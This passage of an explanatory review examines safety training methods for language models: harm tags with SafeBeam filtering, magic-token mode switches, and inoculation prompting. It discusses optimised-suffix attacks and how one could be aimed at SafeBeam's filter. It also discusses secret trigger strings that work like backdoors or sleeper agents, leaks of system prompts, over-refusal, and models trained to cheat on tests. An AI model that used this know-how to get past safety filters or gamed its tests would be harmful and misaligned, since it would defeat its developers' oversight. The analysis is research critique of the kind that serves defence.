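| First find a | 0.24 | 0.015 | Discarded by the filter |
| You should wedge | 0.15 | 0.020 | Discarded by the filter |

Ordinary beam search would have kept "You should call" and "First find a", and the second might have gone on to mention a coat hanger. SafeBeam keeps "First find your", which would probably go on to mention a spare key.

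The filter always discards half of the candidates. With six candidates, it removes three even if all are harmless, based on tiny differences in tag probability, and keeps three even if all are dangerous. The search therefore chooses the safer of the available continuations and refuses only if a refusal is among them. An advantage of comparing candidates is that missing tags in long texts affect them about equally, since they all have the same length at any given step.

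SafeBeam also needs more computation than ordinary beam search, which normally runs the model on k partial responses at each step. SafeBeam has to run it on all k × N candidates to read their tag probabilities. It can reuse the results for the k candidates it keeps, so the total is about N times as much computation.

SafeBeam is part of the software that runs the model, so anyone who downloads the weights can generate text without it. Maini and colleagues released their model publicly, so any protection against users who control the software has to come from pretraining.

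### How much of the improvement comes from the tag

The main result of *Safety Pretraining* is a fall in attack success rate from 38.8% to 8.4%. This rate is how often a model complies with harmful requests from four standard collections. It was measured after pretraining, then instruction tuning, then fine-tuning on the school maths problems of GSM8K. Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on examples of following instructions, which here included safety examples.

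The last round of training contains nothing harmful, but it can weaken a model's earlier safety training. Maini and colleagues say all their models had near-zero attack success rates before this round. But they also report that the standard model's rate nearly quadrupled, which would mean it started at about 10%.

The fall to 8.4% is the effect of the whole package. Maini and colleagues also trained models with only some of the changes.

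| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after maths fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Original text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a danger score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten text | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% |
| Plus harm tags (the full package) | 8.4% |

Filtering alone made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen dangerous text doesn't learn how to respond to it, much as Korbak and colleagues had worried. Adding the rewritten text, refusals and moral education then brought the rate down to 20.0% without any tags.

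The last step accounts for 11.6 of the 30.4 points in the overall fall, or over a third. It combines tags in pretraining, some tagged examples in instruction tuning and, apparently, SafeBeam. Their combined effect is substantial, but most of the fall came from earlier steps.

Maini and colleagues also compared tagging in pretraining with tagging only in instruction tuning. After the maths fine-tuning, the attack success rate was about 8% for the model trained with tags from pretraining and about 30% for the one trained with them only in instruction tuning. They conclude that tags need to be present from pretraining, because what a model learns from tags only in fine-tuning is easily lost.

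That conclusion may be right, but the comparison doesn't isolate the timing. The paper describes the second model as starting from standard pretraining, so it probably also lacked the rewritten text, refusals and moral education. In that case, each model should be compared with an untagged model trained on the same data. Tagging in fine-tuning reduced the rate from 38.8% to about 30%, and tagging in pretraining reduced it from 20.0% to about 8%. Early tagging still had the larger effect, removing more than half of the remaining failures, while late tagging removed less than a quarter. But most of the 22-point gap between the two tagged models reflects their other training data.

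The data changes did little harm to general ability. The average score over nine standard benchmarks was 42.9% with rewritten text, refusals and moral education, compared with 42.8% with the original corpus. Maths scores fell from 7.0% to 4.7%, though a model this small can barely do the problems anyway.

The term "attack success rate" makes these tests sound more adversarial than they are, because nobody optimised the harmful requests against the model. The experiment mainly shows that the safety training survives when a customer with no harmful intent fine-tunes the model on maths. That is useful, but it is different from resisting an attacker.

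### When to start

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) varied the timing of the same changes. Each model had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens, which took six to seven days on 32 Nvidia H100 processors. In four versions, the safety interventions began after 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of training. Until then, each model trained only on safe text, so the 100% version trained on safe text throughout.

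They tested each model after pretraining, after instruction tuning, and after fine-tuning on school maths. They generated responses both with SafeBeam, using ten beams, and with ordinary sampling from the ten most probable tokens.

| Test | Safest starting point, ordinary sampling | Safest starting point, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
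| After harmless maths fine-tuning | About 20% | 0% |
| With an optimised suffix | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

SafeBeam worked best when training included the tags from the start, except against the optimised suffix. This makes sense because SafeBeam depends entirely on how well the model predicts the tag, and an early start gives the model more training at this. With ordinary sampling, models that first trained on safe text for a while did better in most tests. The model trained without the interventions was the least safe straight after pretraining, which agrees with the earlier finding that filtering alone is not enough.

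A model that starts at 0% sees far more rewritten text, refusals and tags than one that starts at 60%, and Sam and colleagues acknowledge that they did not hold these amounts constant. SafeBeam could therefore work better with an early start because the model sees more tagged text. The amount of safety data doesn't explain the results for ordinary sampling, where models did better despite seeing less of it. Starting with plain safe text does seem to help somewhat, but the experiment apparently used one pretraining run for each schedule, so differences between runs could account for some of the benefit.

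The clearest effect appeared after the maths fine-tuning, where models that had started safety training early kept more of their safety. This supports putting safety data into pretraining. A developer who expects customers to fine-tune a model has more reason to start early than one who keeps full control of it.

### Optimised suffixes

Sam and colleagues also ran the only real adversarial test of harm tags in these studies. They used GCG, an automated attack that adds a string of tokens to the end of a harmful request and repeatedly changes them to make a chosen response more likely. They chose the response "Sure" because a model that begins by agreeing often goes on to comply. They ran the attack on each model for 500 steps with full access to the weights.

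With SafeBeam, the models whose interventions started at 20% or 60% resisted these suffixes much better than the model whose interventions started at 0% or the model with no interventions. Sam and colleagues found this surprising, because the earliest start worked best with SafeBeam in every other test. With ordinary sampling, the timing made no noticeable difference.

The attack searched for a suffix that makes the model say "Sure", without trying to change the probability of the harm tag, which SafeBeam then used to filter the result. Someone who knew about the filter could search for a suffix that makes "Sure" more likely and the harm tag less likely. The tag's probability depends on the text so far, including the suffix, so there is no obvious reason why this would fail. The result shows that SafeBeam can help against an attacker who doesn't know about it, but it still needs to be tested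 against one who does.

Even a successful attack on the tag might not completely defeat SafeBeam's search, because SafeBeam ranks continuations against each other. A suffix that lowers every tag probability by the same factor would leave the ranking unchanged. The attacker would have to make harmful continuations rank as safer than harmless ones. That may be harder than suppressing a single refuse token at the start of a response, but none of these studies compared the two.

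### Needless refusals and recognition of harm

A model can be safer simply because it refuses more. Maini and colleagues checked for this with 300 harmless requests on sensitive subjects and found no apparent loss of helpfulness, although elsewhere they mention a modest increase in needless refusals. Sam and colleagues used everyday requests from the Alpaca instruction set. With ordinary sampling, an early start made the models slightly more likely to help. With SafeBeam, it slightly increased needless refusals, but the answers the models did give were more helpful.

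The SafeBeam test also measured how often a model wrote the harm tag itself, and stopped the response when it did. As a second safeguard, a developer could replace the stopped response with a standard refusal. Because the tag is frequent in unsafe training text, a model that had learned the pattern well would often write one early in a harmful answer. Unlike SafeBeam's filter, this rule can stop a response when every continuation is dangerous.

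Sam and colleagues also examined what the models had learned about harmful text. They trained probes on the last layer's activations to tell safe web pages from unsafe ones. The probes worked best on the model trained with tags from the start. Starting early without tags helped only slightly.

Higuchi and colleagues saw the opposite with artificial grammars, where labels slowed recognition. This may be because their labels came first and did not count in the loss, so the models could read the answer instead of working it out. A harm tag appears at unpredictable points and counts in the loss, so a model has to keep judging whether the text is unsafe. If this explanation is right, developers who want a model to recognise harm should make it predict the label, while those who only want to choose between styles can supply the label without training the model to predict it.

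### Training stages

Refusal tokens need two training stages, pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, but the developer doesn't have to repeat the second for every desired refusal rate. In a brief experiment without the tokens, Jain and colleagues tested whether DPO could teach refusals instead. Adding about 2,000 refusals to the fine-tuning data raised the refusal rate on time-dependent questions from 12.1% to 66.8%, while adding them to the DPO data gave a rate of only 21.6%.

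Safety Pretraining also has two stages before the maths test, because its models still go through instruction tuning. That stage includes ordinary safety training, and the models with harm tags get extra tagged examples so that they keep using the tag correctly. The method also requires a lot of work outside the main model's training, including scoring the corpus and generating about 100 billion tokens of rewritten text. None of the models in the main comparison, with or without tags, went through preference training, so the experiments can't show whether harm tags would make it unnecessary.

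## Three safety modes from one fine-tuning run: magic tokens

Si, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training*, let the operator choose the label directly, whereas with a refusal token the model writes the label and the operator only sets a threshold. They fine-tuned a chat model to respond to risky requests in one of three modes: a constructive answer, an unfiltered answer, or a refusal. A short random string in the system message, which they call a magic token, selects the mode. They explicitly claim that one run of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) matches the safety of SFT followed by DPO.

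The team works at Qiyuan Tech in Beijing, and its code is in the public repository of Qihoo 360, a Chinese internet security company. A revised version of the paper by Si and colleagues appeared in March 2026 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference.

The aim was to avoid keeping a separate model for each job. Members of the public would get the constructive mode. If a moderation filter flagged a request, the server would switch to the refusing mode. The company's testers would use the unfiltered mode for red-teaming, attacking the system to find its weaknesses.

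### Three answers to every prompt

Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter chat model from Alibaba, generated its own training data. The English prompts came from a safety dataset that Nvidia published. For each prompt, Qwen3-8B generated all three answers together, following a written safety policy. For a prompt about making an untraceable weapon, the constructive answer explained that this is illegal, the unfiltered one began with a choice of materials, and the third was a refusal.

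The English policy uses Nvidia's AEGIS 2.0 scheme, which describes 14 kinds of risk and what a model may and may not do about each. The Chinese policy uses the categories in an official Chinese document on safety requirements for generative AI, without detailed guidance.

| Training data | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Safety prompts with three answers each | 10,977 | 16,521 |
| Safety answers in total | 32,931 | 49,563 |
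| Ordinary conversations | 39,792 | 20,000 |

Each safety answer appears twice in training, once with the model's reasoning and once without, so the English model trained on about 66,000 safety examples, along with 40,000 ordinary ones. Si and colleagues started with 11,010 English prompts and lost only 33. Qwen3-8B's developers had already given it safety training, but this evidently did little to stop it from writing unfiltered answers in this set-up.

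The training is ordinary conditional training, with the loss

loss = −Σ log p(answer | prompt, mode)

where the sum runs over all the examples, and the string in the system message tells the model the mode. The strings are eight random letters and digits, such as "rfcd9lbo" for the constructive mode. Unlike Korbak and colleagues' "good" token, they are not reserved vocabulary items. The model reads them as a few ordinary fragments of text.

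A meaningless string can work as a label because a model will use any pattern that helps it predict what comes next. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) describes research by Riché and Warncke which found that any fixed pattern in the training data can come to trigger whatever behaviour the model learned alongside it, even if the two are unrelated.

Every safety prompt comes with all three answers, so the prompt carries no information about the mode, and the model can predict the answer well only by reading the string. This is an advantage over labels such as web addresses, which a model can partly ignore because it can infer something about the source from the text itself. Pairing each prompt with all three answers should weaken the link between hostile prompts and hostile answers, at least for prompts that resemble the training data. It doesn't remove the link completely, because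 the first words of an answer still reveal its mode.

### How the judge scores an answer

The team built its own classifier to grade each answer. A harmful answer gets 0, a refusal gets 1, and a safe, constructive answer gets 2. The final score is the average grade as a percentage of the maximum.

A model that refuses everything therefore scores 50, and so does a model that gives harmful answers half the time and constructive ones the other half. Qwen3-8B scored about 60 on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. It could have complied with 40% of them and answered the rest constructively, or complied with none, refused 79% and answered 21% constructively. The 2025 version called this measure a "safety score", and the AAAI version by Si and colleagues uses a better name, "constructive safety score".

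The table gives scores for the main English and Chinese models. S-Eval's attack set consists of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The English average covers five test sets and the Chinese average covers four.

| Model | HarmBench | S-Eval attacks (English) | English average | Chinese average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, unchanged | 60.33 | 69.05 | 78.29 | 73.66 |
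| DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) | 70.33 | 75.63 | 87.45 | 80.27 |
| SFT on constructive answers written on their own | 57.00 | 75.85 | 77.55 | 66.60 |
| SFT on constructive answers written with the other two | 77.33 | 91.44 | 93.03 | 89.13 |
| The same, followed by DPO | 93.17 | 97.75 | 97.58 | 92.80 |
| All three modes in one run, constructive string | 94.83 | 95.50 | 97.55 | 95.03 |

In English, the single run scored 97.55 and the two-stage recipe 97.58. The judge disagreed with human reviewers on about 2.5% of a sample of 2,540 answers, so a 0.03-point gap is too small to separate the two methods. In Chinese, the single run scored 2.2 points higher.

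Si and colleagues also point out that their small model beat DeepSeek-R1, which is more than 80 times larger. This is less impressive than it sounds because they trained their model to give exactly the kind of answer that earns full marks, whereas DeepSeek-R1 might lose points for refusing politely. In addition, the English policy and one of the English test sets both come from the AEGIS 2.0 project.

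The in-house judge makes all of this harder to check. The team reviewed it by hand, and the AAAI version adds that the judge wasn't used in training or in writing the data, which rules out the most obvious kind of circularity. But the reviewers presumably shared the team's view of what counts as constructive, and an outside judge might apply a different standard.

### Where the improvement comes from

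The three-mode model scored 19.3 points higher in English than the unchanged model. Fine-tuning on the constructive answers alone, without magic tokens, raised the score by 14.7 points, so about three quarters of the improvement doesn't depend on the tokens.

It does depend on how Qwen3-8B wrote those answers. Fine-tuning gave a score of 77.55, slightly worse than no fine-tuning, when Qwen3-8B wrote only a constructive answer to each prompt, and 93.03 when it wrote the constructive answer together with the other two. Si and colleagues think the contrast improves the constructive answers. That seems plausible, because a model that has to write a separate refusal may be less likely to hedge or refuse in its constructive answer, and refusals lose half the marks.

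The other 4.5 points came from training on all three modes. A 17.5-point rise on HarmBench contributes 3.5 of them. HarmBench has only 300 prompts but counts as much in the average as a set of almost 2,000. On the general-risk prompts of S-Eval, the score rose only from 98.95 to 99.65.

The gain may come from labelling bad text instead of deleting it, or from training the three-mode model for longer. Both models trained for five passes over their data, but the three-mode model had three times as many safety examples. Training the constructive-only model for as many steps as the three-mode model would help separate the two explanations, but Si and colleagues don't report such a run.

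The comparison with DPO is fairer because both methods learned from the same three answers to each prompt. The DPO run arranged these answers in pairs, preferring constructive answers to both unfiltered and refusing ones, and refusing answers to unfiltered ones. It used a variant of the standard DPO loss, and a different setting might have produced better or worse results.

DPO resisted S-Eval's jailbreak attacks better in English, scoring 97.75 against the single run's 95.50. In Chinese, the single run did better, scoring 94.90 against 91.80 on S-Eval's attacks and 90.94 against 86.89 on an in-house set. All of these tests use fixed sets of prompts, and Si and colleagues don't report searching for prompts that would defeat the single-run model.

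### One stage, or one more stage

The "single stage" starts from Qwen3-8B, a chat model that other developers had already pretrained and post-trained. Si and colleagues list it among the models with standard safety training. Their method relies on that post-training, because a base model could hardly have written 11,000 sets of answers as instructed.

| Recipe | Training stages |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B as released | At least 2 |
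| Three modes in one SFT run | At least 3 |
| SFT followed by DPO | At least 4 |

So the method saves one of at least four stages. That is still useful, because preference training adds settings to tune and another run that can go wrong. The method also needs less preparation than SteerLM, which requires human ratings and a trained predictor. Its extra work is generating three answers, each with reasoning, for every prompt.

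Si and colleagues say that their method significantly reduces training complexity, but they give no training times, and it may not reduce computation. Their single run makes five passes over about 106,000 examples, or 528,000 in total. The two runs it replaces seem to process fewer. Fine-tuning on the constructive answers and ordinary conversations takes about 309,000 examples, and one pass of DPO over all the pairs adds 66,000 answers, or 132,000 if the team duplicated the pairs as it did the answers. This comparison is rough because refusals are short and DPO also has to run a second copy of the model.

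The paper doesn't report any tests of general ability, such as maths or coding, for the fine-tuned models. The data included ordinary conversations to preserve fluency, but it is unclear how well this worked.

### How reliably the strings select a mode

Si and colleagues also ran the English model in each of its modes and had the judge sort the answers.

| String in the system message | Constructive answers | Unfiltered answers | Refusals |
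|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive | 95.8% | 0.6% | 3.6% |
| Unfiltered | 31.8% | 67.8% | 0.4% |
| Refusing | 11.4% | 0.0% | 88.6% |

The safe modes are the more reliable ones, as they should be. In constructive mode, about 3% of answers to S-Eval's attacks were harmful, and the rate on every other set rounded to zero. The refusing mode gave no harmful answers on any set, though it answered about a tenth of the attacks constructively instead of refusing.

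The unfiltered mode gave a safe answer almost a third of the time, partly because some test prompts are harmless, including 250 of the 450 in XSTest. Half of its answers to XSTest were harmful. Si and colleagues report that the mode gave harmful answers to 71% of the unsafe prompts, and conclude that it is sensitive to context and doesn't produce harm indiscriminately.

That conclusion looks too generous given the paper's own figures. Half of the 450 answers, or 225, were harmful. The unsafe prompts account for 142 of these, which leaves about 83 harmful answers to the 250 safe prompts, or one in three. This may not matter to a tester, but it means the mode doesn't limit harmful answers to dangerous requests.

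The refusing mode has a similar problem with caution. It refused 84% of XSTest, or about 378 prompts. Only 200 of the prompts are unsafe, so it must have refused at least 178 of the 250 safe ones. A zero-tolerance mode is meant to be this strict, but when the moderation filter raises a false alarm, the result is likely to be a needless refusal.

Qwen3-8B wrote all three kinds of answer when the team asked it to in plain language, so it could already switch modes to some extent. Si and colleagues did not measure how well the unchanged model follows plain instructions to be constructive, unfiltered or cautious, so it is hard to know how much control the strings add.

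### Two policies in one model

Another version of the model was trained on the English and Chinese data together, with an added policy label, "policy:en-US" or "policy:zh-CN". With the constructive string and the matching policy label, it averaged 97.45 in English and 95.13 in Chinese, almost exactly the same as the two single-language models. One model can evidently learn both sets of data without scoring noticeably worse on these tests.

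It is less clear that the policy labels do anything. Each policy was tied to one language in training, so the model could have learned to choose a policy from the prompt's language instead of the label. Asking a question in English with the Chinese policy label would test this, but Si and colleagues report no such experiment.

The text of the August 2025 version gave this model's averages as 98.58 and 97.31, but its results table had 97.45 and 95.13. The table is right, because its averages agree with the scores for the individual test sets. The AAAI version corrects the text but still says that the model achieves top scores in both languages. That is true in Chinese, but in English the single-language version and the DPO model both scored very slightly higher.

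### The Safety Alignment Margin

Si and colleagues also defined a Safety Alignment Margin to show that the three modes are distinct inside the model. It measures how well the model's scores for the first token of an answer separate into groups.

1. The model answers 1,000 English jailbreak prompts from S-Eval.
2. For each answer, software records the score that the model gave to every token in its vocabulary just before writing the first one.
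3. The judge sorts the answers into constructive, unfiltered and refusing.
4. For each answer, software computes a, the average distance to other answers of the same type, and b, the average distance to answers of the nearest other type.

The separation for one answer is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the margin is the average over all the answers. It can range from −1 to 1. A value near 0 means that the groups overlap, and a value near 1 means that they are tight and far apart. If the average distance to answers of the same type is 0.30 and the distance to the nearest other type is 0.345, for example, then s = 0.045 / 0.345, or about 0.13.

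| Model | Margin |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, unchanged | 0.033 |
| Constructive answers written on their own | 0.026 |
| Constructive answers written with the other two | −0.026 |
| The same, followed by DPO | −0.013 |
| Three-mode model, no string | 0.031 |
| Three-mode model, random string | 0.051 |
| Three-mode model, all three strings | 0.131 |

The value of 0.131 is about four times that of Qwen3-8B and five times the next one, although both versions of the paper describe it as more than an order of magnitude higher than most baselines. A ratio to a negative baseline has no meaning. The value is also low in absolute terms. Si and colleagues describe the clusters as well separated, but by a common rule of thumb for this statistic, a value below 0.25 indicates no substantial grouping.

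The comparison also favours the three-mode model. Its margin of 0.131 comes from 3,000 answers, 1,000 in each mode, while every other value in the table comes from 1,000 answers in one setting. Using three different instructions makes separate groups of answers much more likely, if only because refusals tend to open with the same few words. Without a string, the three-mode model's margin was 0.031, slightly below that of the unchanged Qwen3-8B, so the separation depends on supplying the strings. For a fair comparison, the team could have asked Qwen3-8B in plain words for each of the three kinds of answer and measured its margin over all 3,000.

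Si and colleagues acknowledge that the idea of a margin doesn't naturally apply to models with one mode and that a low value doesn't imply poor safety. But they also present the margin as evidence of the model's robustness, and their results don't support that. The DPO model had a margin below zero but resisted the English jailbreaks better than the three-mode model did.

### With a wrong string, or none

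An operator may forget or mistype the string, so the default behaviour matters. Si and colleagues tested the two-policy model with a random string in place of the correct one, and with no system message.

| Two-policy model | English average | Chinese average | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive string | 97.45 | 95.13 | 96.00 |
| No system message | 93.97 | 91.51 | 89.83 |
| Random string | 90.83 | 88.27 | 84.83 |
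| For comparison, unchanged Qwen3-8B | 78.29 | 73.66 | 60.33 |

This is a good result for cases where the string is left out by accident. Although a third of the safety answers in training were unfiltered, the model without a string still scored far above Qwen3-8B, the model it was fine-tuned from. Si and colleagues attribute this to Qwen3-8B's existing safe behavior, but that can't fully explain an improvement over Qwen3-8B itself. Some of the constructive training must also carry over to prompts without the string.

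A random string did more damage than no string, perhaps because the model has learned that eight random characters signal one of three modes. When the string is unfamiliar, the model may give some weight to each mode, including the unfiltered one.

The averages can't show whether this happened. A score of 90.83 could mean that about 9% of the answers were harmful, or that none were and about 18% were refusals. Si and colleagues gave the full breakdown for the three correct strings but not for the random one, where it matters more.

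### A secret as the only protection

The model that the public would use contains the unfiltered mode, and only the secrecy of the string keeps people out of it. The server adds the system message, which users never see, and Si and colleagues compare the strings to cryptographic secrets. In the AAAI version, they say this design keeps users from triggering the unfiltered mode through prompt injection (instructions that an attacker plants in text the model reads).

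The paper describes its tests with a random string and with no string as adversarial conditions, but neither test involves an adversary. Eight lower-case letters and digits allow about 2.8 trillion combinations, so a random string will almost never be the right one. Testing one usefully shows that the model doesn't respond to just any string, but not how it would hold up against a deliberate attack. A real attacker would look for the string itself, or for some other input that has the same effect on the model.

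The 2025 version presented these results as assurance against prompt injection. The AAAI version replaces that passage with a paragraph headed "Token Security", which says that the string needs the same protection as any system prompt. This claim is more modest, but system prompts are not a safe place for secrets, as the title of *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) indicates.

That risk is smaller than it might seem, because a public service would normally have the constructive string in its system message, so a leak would not reveal the string for the unfiltered mode. The unfiltered string could leak from wherever the company keeps or uses it, including its training data, logs and red-teaming servers. Anyone who learned it could use it until the company retrained the model, because the model learns the string in training and the company can't change it in a settings file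 as it could a password.

It also isn't known whether the string would work if a user typed it into an ordinary message. The string is normal text, so the model would receive the same characters, only in a different place. A server could delete the exact string from everything users send as a simple precaution, though Si and colleagues don't discuss this.

Lee and colleagues, at the South Korean company Naver, built a similar switch and were clearer about who it is meant to stop. They trained models to refuse questions about hazardous biology unless a reserved token appears just before the answer. They assume that the provider controls the software and that an attacker sees only the model's output and token scores. They say explicitly that the method can't handle an attacker who has the weights.

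The researchers also tested what happens when a user types the token into a question. Their main model refused 86.3% of the hazardous questions without the token and slightly more, 88.8%, with it. The public version of the tokeniser, the software that cuts text into tokens, didn't recognise the token and split it into five ordinary pieces. In that case the model refused 97.3%. Typing the token doesn't help a user get around the refusals, probably because in fine-tuning it came directly before the answer, where only the server can write.

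This arrangement is stronger than a secret string because everyone can know the token, as long as the server controls the place where it works. Lee and colleagues never need to use the token in public service, while Si and colleagues want their own staff to use the unfiltered mode. Neither team tested against an attacker who searches for a substitute for the token, and both methods leave the dangerous behaviour in the weights.

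### The resemblance to backdoors

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone deliberately trains into a model so that it appears only after a particular trigger. To create one, they mix examples of bad behaviour after the trigger with examples of good behaviour without it, then train the model as usual. Magic tokens use much the same method, with the unfiltered string as the trigger, so the model behaves well for everyone who doesn't have that string.

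In the best-known experiments, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained "sleeper agents". Si and colleagues describe these models as helpful under most conditions but harmful when a covert signal appeared, such as a particular year. Supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and even adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks against it, did not reliably remove the behaviour. Adversarial training may even have taught the models to hide their triggers better.

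Si and colleagues reply that their strings are explicit instructions for use in secure, auditable environments, and that the unfiltered mode is an openly disclosed tool for internal testing. They say their work doesn't enable sleeper agents but provides tools to "detect, control, and prevent them".

The first part of this reply is reasonable. The developer of a backdoor usually hides it from the model's owner, whereas here the owner asked for it and the paper describes it. But the model works the same way in both cases, and the trigger is just as hidden from users. The paper even advertises the switching as "stealthy". The second part of the reply is untested, because Si and colleagues didn't try to detect or remove a backdoor in any model, including their own.

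If Hubinger and colleagues' result carries over, the unfiltered mode could also be hard to remove. A company that later tried to remove it might fine-tune the model on safe answers, see only safe answers in its tests, and still have a model that responds to the old string. The sleeper agents were built to be persistent and these models were not, so the mode may be easier to remove, but someone would have to test that using the string.

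*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a study of backdoors in fine-tuned models, suggests that the gate-like mechanism behind these backdoors could also serve as an explicit, inspectable switch, for example to restrict an agent to structured tool calls. Such a switch is much less worrying when all its settings are safe. For example, leaking a secret that unlocks a read-only mode would do little harm.

### What the team released

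Si and colleagues did not release the model because the unfiltered mode made release too risky, as they explain in the notes to their code repository, *LLMs Safety Control*. This was sensible, since the protection is limited once outsiders have the weights. They could then make unlimited attempts to trigger the unfiltered mode, with no server to filter their messages or detect suspicious behaviour.

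They instead published a related model, TinyR1-Safety-8B, which has no secret strings. Users choose a mode by writing "Safety Mode: Positive" or "Safety Mode: Rejective" in the system message, and there is a third setting for requests unrelated to safety. According to the notes, the model exposes only safe behaviours and shares the original's training pipeline, with changes for public use. The notes don't specify whether those changes removed the unfiltered answers from the training data, which would be worth stating because the model could have a hidden trigger.

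Qihoo 360's *MergeR1-32B*, a larger model from an overlapping team, also uses plain words as labels. It scored 89.5 for constructive safety on public test sets and 86.5 on an in-house one, compared with 64.5 and 55.8 for Qwen3-32B, a standard model of the same size. To combine reasoning, instruction following and safety in one model, the team used three rounds of supervised fine-tuning instead of a single run.

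The instructions for MergeR1-32B recommend one system message for maths and science, another for tasks with strict formatting rules, and "Safety Mode: Positive" for safety questions. The operator therefore has to know what kind of question it is before sending it to the model. A malicious user can present a dangerous request as a chemistry problem, and Qihoo 360 gives no safety scores for the model with the maths and science message.

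## Labels used in training and left out in use: inoculation

In inoculation prompting, the developer labels the unwanted behaviour during training and never supplies the label afterwards, in the hope that the behaviour won't appear without it. Si and colleagues, by contrast, put a magic token in the system message whenever the model runs, to select the safe mode. MeCo adds a cooldown so that the model won't depend on labels that are missing in use, but inoculation relies on that dependence.

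The label is usually a plain instruction to misbehave. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) worked on the idea separately and published it that October in two papers, both called *Inoculation Prompting*. The papers address training data that teaches something useful and something harmful at once, where cleaning the data would be expensive or impossible.

### Code that cheats on its test

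Suppose a training request asks for a Python function that returns the largest number in a list. The request includes one test, which checks that the function returns 9 for the list [3, 9, 4]. The training answer returns 9 for every list, so it passes the test and an automatic check accepts it. A model trained on thousands of such pairs learns some Python, but it also learns to cheat on tests.

To inoculate the model, the developer adds a sentence to each training request asking for code that passes the given test and fails on other inputs, but leaves the answers unchanged. Returning 9 now follows the instructions, so the model can learn the syntax without learning to give fake solutions to ordinary requests. In use, the developer leaves the sentence out, and the model should write a function that actually finds the largest number.

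Korbak and colleagues had to score every sentence to label it. Inoculation needs only a description of the bad behaviour, which the developer can add to all the data, but the developer has to know what that behaviour is.

### Models, traits and results

Wichers and colleagues tested four kinds of training data.

| Model | Useful skill | Unwanted trait | Result of inoculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 7B base | Writing Python | Cheating on the visible test | Two of four labels gave more correct code than before fine-tuning |
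| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Scoring restaurant reviews | Giving high scores to any review that mentions ambience | The best label recovered most of the lost accuracy |
| Gemma 2B Instruct | Finding greatest common divisors | Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | Most labels saying that the user was right reduced agreement, usually with a small loss of accuracy |
| Qwen 2 7B base | Writing persuasive replies | Harassment | Four of five labels beat a safety instruction added only in use |

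The wording of the label mattered a lot. In the divisor task, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" as if it was. Preliminary runs suggested that inoculation weakens with longer training on the cheating and harassment data.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) later repeated the coding experiment on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. Without inoculation, the model cheated on 96.3% of new problems. With an English label, it cheated on 4.9% and wrote correct code for 65.4%. This version also mixed in honest solutions without the label, so the improvement can't be attributed to the label alone.

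Tan and colleagues worked mainly with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In one test, they fine-tuned it on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training label said that the model always speaks Spanish, the fine-tuned model answered other questions in English, often still in capitals. When the label mentioned capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation. In another test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. Without labels, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. Labelling only the Spanish half made it reliably answer in French.

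Tan and colleagues then studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. For instance, a model that learns to write insecure code may start giving dangerous medical advice. One label, describing the assistant as malicious and evil, greatly reduced the unrelated bad behavior for three datasets: insecure code, cheating on evaluation metrics, and odd tastes in art and music. The models still learned the narrow habits, including writing insecure code. Tan and colleagues suggest that the label described the broad malice and not the narrow habits.

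### Less pressure to change

Tan and colleagues propose that the label makes the bad answers less surprising. Treat a whole answer as a single choice to which the model gives probability p. Training then pushes up the model's score for that choice with strength

push = 1 − p

Suppose, with invented numbers, that before fine-tuning the model cheats with probability 0.02 on an ordinary request and 0.8 when asked to cheat. Training on examples of cheating then pushes the model towards cheating with a strength of 0.98 without the label and 0.2 with it. With the label, the model already does most of what the examples would train it to do, so there is less pressure to change its general behaviour.

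Several results fit this account. Tan and colleagues found that a meaningless string did not work as a label, and neither did a sentence of similar style that left out the bad behaviour. After they taught a smaller Qwen model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, "You are Bob." inoculated it against Spanish. A character called Alice, who wrote in capitals, worked less well. Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each label brought out the trait before training and compared this with how well the label inoculated. The correlations were 0.57 for cheating by Mixtral (another model they trained on the coding data), 0.57 for agreeing with users, 0.69 for harassment and 0.90 for the restaurant reviews.

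One of their results fits less well: some labels inoculated the Qwen 2 base model even though none made it cheat before training. Perhaps these labels raised the probability of cheating by too little to show up in samples. Or the model may have learned to cheat only when it sees the label. In that case the label redirects the learning more than it reduces it, and the trait is still in the model.

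Tan and colleagues could bring back broad misalignment in inoculated models with system prompts about the security of the model's code. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation made two of the six models they tested more willing to follow instructions to misbehave. They suggest adding training examples in which the model refuses such instructions.

### When the trait comes back

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, including Tan, studied the problem in detail in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). The title refers to misalignment that appears only when something in the prompt resembles the training context.

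Eight copies of GPT-4.1 were fine-tuned on insecure code under the "malicious, evil" label, then asked eight open-ended questions, 100 times each, under various system prompts. These inoculated models gave misaligned answers under harmless prompts, including some that asked only for honesty or frankness. The original GPT-4.1 and copies fine-tuned on secure code did not. The highest reported rate of misaligned answers from the inoculated models is 31%.

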